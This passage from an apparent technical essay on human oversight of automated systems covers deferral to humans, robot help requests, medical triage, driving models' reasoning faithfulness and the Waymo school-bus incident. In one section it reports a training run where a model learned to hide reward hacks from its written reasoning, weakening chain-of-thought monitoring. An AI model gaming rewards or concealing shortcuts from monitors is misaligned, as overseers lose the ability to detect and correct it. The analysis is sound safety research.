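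A model and a human combined can also do worse than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets, and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but 0.45 for a system that chose between them by confidence. Good results for the model and the operator separately are therefore weak evidence that the pair will perform well.

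### What these methods need to know about the human

Training a system to defer requires examples of the human's decisions on cases with known answers. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs only a record of whether the human was wrong, not which wrong answer they gave. In the annotator test, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict human errors and used its predictions for another 50,000.

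The shuttle company would have to stage most of its examples because real failures are rare. If operators got 20 of 1,000 staged requests wrong, their true error rate could be from about 1 to 3 percent. The threshold for handing over would then be between roughly 1.5 and 3.5 percent, so even after 1,000 trials the company would not know whether to call an operator for a 2.6 percent alarm.

The basic methods also assume that the human stays the same. Madras and colleagues treat the human as a fixed black box, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the expert as a fixed predictor. Real operators get tired, leave and receive new screens. The referral rule also changes them, because a machine that keeps the easy cases takes away the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed. The rule still refers cases to them based on their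 past performance.

Newer work relaxes this assumption. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary while the system learns from a stream of cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent methods for handling incomplete records of experts' decisions, controlling workload and adapting to conditions that shift over time. All such methods still need feedback. If an operator's error rate rose from 2 to 10 percent, 50 requests would contain about five errors instead of one. Someone would still have to find out which answers were wrong, and in a control room that may become clear only after an accident.

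### KnowNo

KnowNo is a method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model scores all five, and the program keeps every option whose score passes a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if several remain, a person chooses between them.

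The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration on 400 example situations, so that the right action stays among the remaining options at least as often as the user requires, for instance 85 percent of the time. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score the right action received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

They compared KnowNo on real robots with a simpler method, which adds options in order of score until their total passes a limit.

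| Task and target | Method | Tasks completed | Tasks with a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 51% | 0% |

Asking a human for help helped a great deal, but the robots asked in most tasks. In the kitchen, KnowNo missed its 85 percent target even though 87 percent of its plans were correct, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of action and assumes that the robot's description of the scene is correct.

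It also assumes that the human always answers correctly, which amounts to setting *q* to zero. If people answered 10 percent of requests wrongly, success in the kitchen could fall by up to 7 percentage points. KnowNo does not account for *L* either, so the same threshold applies to a metal bowl in a microwave and to the wrong brand of soda, unless the designer sets a stricter target for dangerous tasks and accepts more requests.

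The method's best feature is that a weaker language model leads to more questions rather than more mistakes, at least in situations like those used for calibration. With GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, while the share of tasks in which the system asked for help rose to 86 percent.

### CoDoC

CoDoC divides medical images between an existing AI model and clinicians. Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer* explains that it is an add-on that leaves the model unchanged. It learns from past cases that record the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. Suppose that among 1,000 scans with middling scores the model was wrong on 60 and the clinicians on 25, while among 1,000 scans with very low scores the model was wrong on two and the clinicians on six. CoDoC would send scans with middling scores to clinicians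 and let the model clear those with very low scores.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues compared CoDoC with British breast screening, in which two readers examine each scan and a further review settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66 percent. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15 percent with three of five commercial AI systems. The team also found cases in which no deferral rule based on a confidence score could have helped significantly, as can happen when the score does not indicate when the model is wrong.

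Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The calculations used old scans that clinicians had read during their normal work. If CoDoC removed two-thirds of that work, clinicians would see far fewer plainly healthy scans, and might become more alert or more inclined to suspect cancer. Either would change the error rates that CoDoC relies on to divide scans between the model and the clinicians. The 66 percent reduction is therefore good evidence that the model and the clinicians make different mistakes, but weaker evidence of how much work a hospital would save.

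Later systems use the same idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes one for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, and dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 percent. *DeCoDe* (2025) also lets the model and the clinician work on a case together, and uses a model that works through human-readable concepts.

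### Competence-aware systems

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, replace the choice between machine and human with four levels of autonomy:

- No autonomy: a person performs the action.
- Verified autonomy: the system needs approval before it acts.
- Supervised autonomy: the system acts while a person watches and can override it.
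- Unsupervised autonomy: the system acts alone.

The system records human approvals, refusals and overrides, and estimates how likely each is in a given situation. It then plans the route to its goal with the lowest total penalty, which includes the human's effort. A list specifies which levels of autonomy it may use in each situation, and it must get a person's permission before trying a level that the list forbids.

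In a simulation, a delivery robot navigated a campus with busy crossings and different kinds of doors. It requested approval for 46 percent of its actions in the first run. By run 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it left 12.5 percent of actions to a person and did the rest alone. When its starting points and destinations varied, it needed about 375 pieces of feedback and 450 runs to settle on the best level of autonomy almost everywhere.

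In another simulation, the right kind of help depended on timing. A car had to drive into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could wait for approval before pulling out, but waiting in the oncoming lane was dangerous, so the permitted levels there were direct human control and supervised autonomy.

Basich and colleagues assume that the human's feedback is consistent and eventually stabilises. They define competence by what the human will allow, so a supervisor who underestimates the robot makes it less competent by definition. Overestimating the robot is more dangerous. Under supervised autonomy, the absence of an override counts in the robot's favour, but an inattentive supervisor produces the same record as an attentive one who sees nothing wrong. A system that learns from this record could give the robot more autonomy because its supervisor has stopped paying attention.

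### Taking and returning control over time

The methods so far mostly handle one case at a time, but a machine that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another. For instance, a software agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then misread the consequences. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) therefore treat delegation as a continuous problem, in which a supervisor chooses when to take control, how carefully to check and when to give control back.

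They model the rate of incidents with a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of more. In simplified form, the rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + (1 − *e*) × Σₖ φ(*t* − *t*ₖ)

where μ is the ordinary rate, *e* is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1, and φ is the extra risk from an earlier incident at time *t*ₖ, which fades with time.

A shuttle example shows what memory adds. Suppose the chance of a harmful decision is normally 0.5 percent, jumps by 6 percentage points after an incident, and then falls back:

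*p*(*t*) = 0.005 + 0.06 × exp(−*t*/10), with *t* in minutes

This stays above the threshold of 0.025 for about 11 minutes, so an operator should keep control for that long. A second incident after five minutes would extend the period to about 21 minutes. If each change of control has its own drawbacks, the operator should wait longer before handing control back.

Yan and colleagues looked for such clustering in AI agent records. They fitted their model to sessions of coding agents and tested it on 78 further sessions with 52 incidents. Taking earlier incidents into account improved predictions of when incidents would occur, equivalent to making each incident about 21 percent more likely under the model. The 90 percent interval for the improvement excluded zero, and a separate set of 950 agent runs also showed an improvement. The coding sample is small, its labels are provisional, and an unusually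 hard task could produce a cluster without one error causing the next. The cause of a cluster matters little for predicting incidents, but it matters a great deal for whether checking would prevent later incidents.

The rest of the evidence comes from a simulator. Yan and colleagues trained a switching policy with a memory of recent incidents and compared it with never switching. The policy achieved 93 percent of the improvement of an approximate benchmark with full information when starting under AI control, and 75 percent when starting under human control. A version without a memory of when incidents occurred did worse than leaving the human in charge throughout. However, adding this memory didn't improve results with two of the other training methods they tried. The reported intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

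The optimal amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. In runs that began under AI control, the human was in charge 0.9 percent of the time when incidents had half the usual tendency to trigger others, 46 percent at the standard setting and 74 percent at one and a half times that tendency. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value reduced the human's share from 76 to 14 percent and increased incidents from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. "Optimal" here means best for whoever's costs are in the formula, so if the people at risk are not the ones paying for supervision, their losses have to be included deliberately.

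Some of these conclusions follow almost directly from how the simulator was built. In it, full checking removes all the extra risk from earlier incidents, so human control becomes more valuable as incidents cluster more strongly. It is also built so that the supervisor sees every incident immediately, checking does not change how severe an incident is, and the human is ready to work as soon as they take over. Studies of drivers, however, suggest that recovery can take 15 seconds or more. A supervisor who needed time to understand the situation might do better to take over earlier, keep control for longer, or leave the machine alone.

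The policy also sets only how often control changes hands. At the highest rate, the average wait is one thirty-second of the whole run, or 15 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out. Their method is therefore more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a coding agent over an afternoon than for deciding whether a shuttle should brake.

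### When the estimate of *p* is wrong

Any rule of this kind needs an estimate of *p*, and the estimate is least reliable outside the competence boundary, where it matters most. When the model gave "cyclist" a share of 99.7 percent for a loose horse, the estimated chance of error would have been 0.3 percent. This is far below the 2.5 percent threshold, so under the rule the shuttle would not hand over to a human.

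The problem also arises with ordinary data. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, tested a model for finding additional illnesses in medical records. The model's measured uncertainty was zero for 86 percent of patients, so a rule based on uncertainty alone could refer at most 14 percent to a human. This rule raised the F1 score only from 0.70 to 0.73. A learned referral rule that also used uncertainty reached 0.82, but referred 49 percent of patients. Learning when to refer helped, but the rule was learned from past patients and could still fail on a new kind of patient.

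One option is to set different thresholds for different answers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. A shuttle could require more certainty before treating something as a shadow than before treating it as a car, because only wrongly classifying something as a shadow makes it drive on. This is sensible and easy to implement, but it would not help with a hose that the model classifies as a shadow with near-certainty.

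It is more cautious to use the highest plausible value of *p* than the best estimate. By the rule used earlier for clean driving records, it takes about 120 similar cases without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 0.025. With no similar cases, the upper limit is 1, and the shuttle should always stop or ask. Deciding which cases count as similar is difficult. If the software classifies the hose as a shadow, it will count thousands of harmless shadows as similar cases, which could make the upper limit far too low.

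Fixed rules avoid the live estimate by forcing a handover or a stop in specified circumstances. The UN regulation on lane keeping does this when a car approaches the end of its permitted conditions. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up to the work on competence-aware systems, the planner likewise cannot choose a level of autonomy that its list excludes, however favourable that level looks. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should gain autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a control action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. For the hose, the signal could be a disagreement between laser and camera, the action could be automatic braking, and the person could be the duty operator.

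The same trade-off applies to fixed rules. Suppose a rule required shuttles to call an operator at every emergency vehicle, and the fleet met 12 an hour. If operators were wrong 2 percent of the time, those calls would cost 3,000 an hour. They would be worthwhile only if the shuttles' own decisions there would be harmful more than 2.5 percent of the time, the same threshold as before. With a fixed rule, however, people estimate *p* in advance for a whole class of situations, using test results and accident records instead of the model's confidence in the moment, and they can debate the estimate before anyone is in danger.

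This makes fixed rules the better choice for situations that are dangerous, easy to name and detectable by an independent sensor. The cost rule is more useful for the many milder cases inside the competence boundary, where there are enough records to check its estimates. Some fixed rules should also restrict the operator. For instance, a vehicle could stay behind a school bus while the bus's stop sign is out, whatever the remote assistant answers. This would have prevented the error in Austin if the vehicle's own sensors had recognised the sign.

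## Recording how the model reached its output and checking the record

A fixed rule or a cost calculation can send a case to the operator, but the operator still has to work out how the model interpreted the scene. To make this possible, the system has to record how the model reaches its output as it runs, and somebody has to check that the record is faithful.

Suppose five cones close the right-hand lane 40 metres ahead of a shuttle. The left lane is open, and the shuttle plans to move into it. Each kind of evidence would show something different:

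| Evidence | What it might show at the cones | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate outputs | Boxes around four of the five cones, the expected path of a van in the left lane, and the shuttle's planned path | Almost none, because the system computes them anyway |
| Attribution map | The camera image, with the parts that most influenced the plan coloured in | From one extra pass through the model to several hundred |
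| Named concepts | "Lane closed: 0.92; workers present: 0.08" | Many hand-labelled examples |
| Written reasoning | "Move left because cones close the right lane" | Time to generate the words before the shuttle acts |
| Log for later review | All of the above, with the camera images, laser readings, software version and operator's answer | Storage |

Intermediate outputs are the easiest to check. If the fifth cone has no box and the planned path runs over it, anyone looking at the camera image can see the mistake. But these outputs exist only if engineers built the system in stages, and a model that goes straight from images to a path may have no list of cones to display. Even if the screen shows boxes around all five cones, the planner may not take them into account, and the shuttle could still hit them. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners hardly changed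 their paths when the camera images were badly corrupted, but reacted strongly to changes in the vehicle's reported speed.

An *attribution map* might show that the plan depends mostly on the tail lights of the car ahead, which has just moved left. In that case, the shuttle would be following the car and might drive into the closure on a day without one to follow. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, which takes about one extra backward pass through the network. Another reruns the model once for each patch of the image, with that patch covered. With 196 patches and a tenth of a second per run, this takes about 20 seconds, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for most handovers.

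Engineers can obtain named concepts in two ways. In a *concept bottleneck*, the model scores a list of concepts that people chose, then decides from those scores alone. An engineer can set "lane closed" to zero and see how the plan changes. Engineers can also train a small probe to read a concept from the activations of an already trained model. The probe can show that the model contains information about the closure, but not that the model uses it.

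Vision-language-action models produce written reasoning, and several research groups now use them for driving as well as for robot arms. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these driving models, notes that long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) keeps the text short and takes 99 milliseconds to get from camera images to a planned path. A shuttle at 25 mph covers about 1.1 metres in that time.

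Video takes up most of the space in a log. If each shuttle has six cameras that record 5 megabits per second each, the fleet produces 2.7 terabytes of video an hour. The boxes, paths and sentences might take up a hundredth of that. The company could keep those for every trip and save video only around alarms, but it would then have no video of the failures that its monitor missed. Alpamayo-R1 builds each path from random noise, so the same images can lead to different paths. The log therefore also needs to include the random numbers the model used, so that an engineer can reproduce the path the vehicle took.

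### How to test an explanation

An explanation can look sensible even if it has nothing to do with the model. For example, a map that only highlights sharp edges will pick out orange cones on grey tarmac whatever the model has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or progressively through the whole network, and compared the maps from before and after. A network with random weights knows nothing about cones, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. Their simplest example is a model with two inputs:

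*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient explanation is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂). If randomisation changes the weights from (5, 0.1) to (0.2, 3), the explanation switches from emphasising the first input to emphasising the second, as it should.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the test because their maps did not depend on the model's weights. Researchers have since applied the test to object detectors, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), and to newer image classifiers. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the method passed because randomising the weights changed its maps a great deal.

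The result also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right label, and on these guided backpropagation passed too. A method may therefore fail because the test pictures were unsuitable. A pass is also weak evidence, because it shows that the map depends on the model's weights but not that it highlights the right parts of the image.

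Engineers can check an explanation more directly by removing whatever it cites from the input. If the shuttle moves left because of the cones, it should stay in its lane when an engineer erases them from the images. The edit has to remove the cones' shadows and reflections too, and leave no smudge that the model could react to instead.

If the model writes out its reasoning, an engineer can also change the text while keeping the images the same. If the engineer changes the sentence to "stay in lane because the road is clear" and the shuttle still moves left, the sentence did not determine the path.

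### Driving models that write out their reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both tests on driving models. To test the written reasoning, they gave each of four models altered versions of its own reasoning and measured how far its planned path moved on average. Even a harmless rewording shifts the path slightly, so they subtracted that effect. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The figures are in metres, and those for ORION come from a different set of scenes.

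| Model | Text deleted | Decision in the text changed | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to text that called for a different manoeuvre. The presence of text seems to affect them more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, the newer NVIDIA model, did respond to the meaning, but the effect was only a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras.

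Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. That seems right for ORION, but the comparison is a harsh test of Alpamayo-1.5, because the cameras also show where the road goes, and no sentence about cones could replace that information. A bigger limitation is that the distance measure doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

*VLADriveBench* (2026), a separate test in a driving simulator, also found that reasoning affected the actions of Alpamayo-1.5 but not those of ORION. The paper treats its effect sizes as upper bounds because the Alpamayo models were trained on real footage and their perception was probably less accurate in the simulator.

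In the other test, Manalu and colleagues took 425 cases across three models and erased an object that the model had named as its reason. In their new text, the models never treated the erased object as still present, which is encouraging. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text, and the paper does not report how often this happened.

They also counted how often the path in unedited outputs ended on the side the text had stated. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes (93 percent). Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 (46 percent) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49 percent), both close to chance.

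The Alpamayo figures may overstate how often the model's text contradicts its path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the vehicle's original heading because the road bent right. Within the lane, the vehicle had moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the model had written. A count based on where the path ends could record this as a contradiction.

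Road bends probably can't explain everything, since they should go left and right about equally often and cancel out on average. Yet Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart at the median. That small gap could be partly due to chance, since the nudges were small and there were 155 scenes.

Yu and colleagues had people judge 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5, each containing a written explanation and a driving path. One person labelled most of them. The labellers rejected a third of the explanations as unreliable, usually because they relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. That left 74 of the 150 outputs, about half, with a reliable explanation and a path that matched it.

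The text was reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but only 16 of 42 lane changes, so it would be least dependable at the cones, where the shuttle has to change lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, and ordinary driving would probably give better figures.

Even an unfaithful text can help identify unsafe paths. Among the reliable texts, 26 did not match their paths, and 7 of those paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 paths that matched. Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each text with a description of its path relative to the lane. The best version of this check caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms.

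It did less well as an alarm for danger, flagging 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. At that rate, checking every shuttle every 10 seconds would produce about 14,000 false alarms an hour across the fleet. People had already removed the unreliable texts by hand, which nobody could do in a moving vehicle.

### Whether reasoning improves the driving

NVIDIA trained small driving models on the same data with and without written reasoning. In difficult scenes, the best of six paths from the reasoning model was on average 0.87 metres from the path the human driver took over the next six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for the model without reasoning. The reasoning model left the road in 11 percent of 75 simulated scenarios, compared with 17 percent for the other model. It also had close encounters with other road users in 3 percent of scenarios rather than 4 percent, but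 the margins of error were 2 to 3 percentage points, so this difference may be due to chance.

This is reasonable evidence that learning to reason improves driving somewhat, but it doesn't show that the written sentence determines the path. A model may learn to detect cones by learning to write about them, yet still plan the path directly from the images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that faster models may keep the benefits of such training without keeping the reasoning faithful.

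Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo models on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

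Developers can also reward agreement between text and path directly. *Alpamayo-R1* reports what happened when NVIDIA added one reward at a time:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Agreement of text and action | Distance from human path | Close encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
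| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasoning improved the explanations, but they matched the car's behaviour less often. Adding a reward for agreement between explanation and behaviour raised that agreement to 0.85 and also improved the car's path.

There are reasons to doubt the 0.85. The reward came from a simple rule that turns the text and the path into labels such as "accelerate" and "keep lane" and checks whether they match. The reported score appears to use the same kind of rule. A similar rule that Yu and colleagues built with the same labels caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches people had found, and raised 13 false alarms. Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning aimed at agreement, but people still found a mismatch in about a quarter of its reliable texts. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested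 had no reinforcement learning, so its poor results don't count against the 0.85.

Agreement also does not establish faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues divide the process into a chain of scene, description, justification, decision and path. In a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before, so every link is consistent. They prove that any faithful model would pass a perfect check of these links, but an unfaithful model can also pass if it computes the path some other way and produces a coherent explanation alongside it.

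AutoVLA may be an example. Its path nearly always matched its text, yet changing the decision in the text had little effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both. Yu and colleagues cite a test in which disturbing Alpamayo-R1's sensors changed its path 5.3 times as much when the text also changed, but a larger disturbance could have changed both.

Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a critic that rewards consistency along the whole chain. Its faithfulness score was 4 percent higher than that of a model trained by the current standard method, but the gain is small and the measure is close to the one they rewarded. The better evidence is that it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare events the researchers edited into images.

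### When the explanation is a training target

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a *reward hack*, is a way of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. With this penalty, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

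According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the same training. If the number of shortcuts rose by as much, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, for example from 112 of 1,000 to about 459 of 1,260. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. This was a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

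The loss matters because the reasoning had been useful for monitoring. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a language model was much better at catching another model's shortcuts when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions and outputs.

The shuttle company could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose the shuttle's text often includes "unsure whether the lane is closed", and an operator gets a call each time it does. If the company penalises those calls in training and the penalty also affects how the shuttle writes its text, the shuttle may learn to omit the phrase while remaining just as unsure. The company would see fewer calls and more confident explanations, and could easily mistake both for progress.

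NVIDIA's reward for agreement is less risky than Google's accidental penalty because it rewards text that matches the path instead of penalizing an admission. Text that the rule cannot interpret scores zero, so vague text earns no reward. But the model can still earn the reward by writing a sentence to fit a path it would have chosen anyway.

A developer can train on explanations, but their scores are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. The developer would need some tests that never influence training, such as erasing cones, editing sentences and having people review a random sample. It should also disclose which kinds of evidence it trained on, since a regulator could not tell from the text.

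### Interpretable models

These tests are necessary because the explanation is separate from the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that high-stakes systems should avoid this problem by using interpretable models. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right nine times out of ten, the user cannot tell when it is wrong.

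Rudin prefers models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. One of her examples uses three rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that some American courts use. She argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model often doesn't have to be less accurate, especially when the data already consist of meaningful facts such as age.

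The individual pixels in a camera image have no meaning on their own, and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises cones in the rain. Rudin's group has built image models that explain a classification by comparing parts of the image with stored examples, but a network that is itself hard to interpret still computes how similar they are.

An imperfect explanation can also be useful. Among the 100 reliable texts that Yu and colleagues studied, a path that did not match its text was about ten times as likely to be unsafe as one that did, although only nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. Rudin could fairly reply that the text then serves as an alarm, and that nobody should present it to an operator as the reason for the manoeuvre.

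Her argument is strongest for the part of the system that turns detected objects into a decision. A network could find the cones, and a readable rule could then bar the shuttle from any lane with two or more cones across it. If the rule has no other input, the list of detected cones is faithful evidence by construction. But the rule ignores everything missing from the list, such as a worker waving traffic through.

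It is unclear how much worse a readable planner would drive than an opaque one. NVIDIA compared its reasoning model with another opaque model, so its results don't show the difference. For a system that can injure people, the developer should have to try a readable planner first and show how much worse it performs.

A readable rule would not have helped when the shuttle misclassified a fire hose as a shadow, because the hose would never have been on the list of detected objects. But an engineer who read the log afterwards could see at once that the detector had failed and the rule had worked as written.

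## Presenting evidence and requests to the operator

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

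This sequence comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Before the agent answered, three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo. Counting the Waymo and a car that followed it, six vehicles passed the bus.

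The NTSB has not established why the agent answered "No". Its preliminary report does not describe the images the agent had, how old they were, how long the agent took or how certain the car's own software was. The senator's office left open whether the agent knew the American rule, but someone working in Michigan probably did, and the question was about the lights, not the law. The passing cars may have made the agent think the signals were off, though that is a guess. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the other cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, in which one of those cars passed after the Waymo had sent the question.

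A full explanation may take a while. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened. Meanwhile, the federal road safety regulator is reviewing whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

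### What a better request could have changed

Even without knowing the cause, we can see that the question was flawed because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could therefore mean either "that is not a school bus" or "its lights are off". The request could have had separate questions about the lights and the stop arms, with evidence for each answer: an enlarged view of the stop arms, a few seconds of video and the time of recording. Video matters because a still image can show a flashing light at a moment when it is off. Koopman mentions that online tracking software gives the positions of school buses. A match with a bus on its route would have been evidence from outside the car.

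The two answers also carry very different risks. A wrong "Yes" costs a short wait. A wrong "No" sends a car past children who may be crossing the road. In the shuttle fleet, harm costs 10,000 and stopping costs 80, so a shuttle should pass the bus only if the chance that the signals are active is below 80/10,000, or 0.8 percent. Operators there answer wrongly 2 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the signals are active after an operator says "No":

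| Shuttle's own estimate that signals are active | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 0.4% |

One operator's "No" is enough only if the shuttle's own estimate that the vehicle is a school bus was below about 28 percent. A shuttle that has already stopped for what looks like a school bus will usually be above that, so it should need a second operator's opinion before it passes. The second operator has to look at fresh video, because two people who see the same misleading picture are likely to make the same mistake. Waiting may be simpler, since the bus will fold in its stop arms and leave.

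The car could also reject advice that contradicts its sensors. But the fixed rule for school buses suggested earlier works only if the car detects the stop arm, and this car presumably sent its question because its software could not answer it reliably. Under a stricter rule, a car that has stopped for a possible school bus would move only when its sensors show that the stop arms are folded or the bus is gone, or when a second operator watching live video clears it to move. The drawback is that the car would sometimes stop for a yellow bus parked for the day and hold up traffic until somebody cleared the car to move.

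### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The request could also include the model's reasons, which might help the operator spot a bad one. Medicine has the best evidence on whether this works.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They judged two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Accuracy without AI was 73 percent,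 and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95 percent interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have reversed more than half of it or made it slightly worse. On the best estimates, AI with heatmaps would help on balance only if clinicians had the standard model in at least 67 percent of cases. Without heatmaps, they would need it in at least 80 percent.

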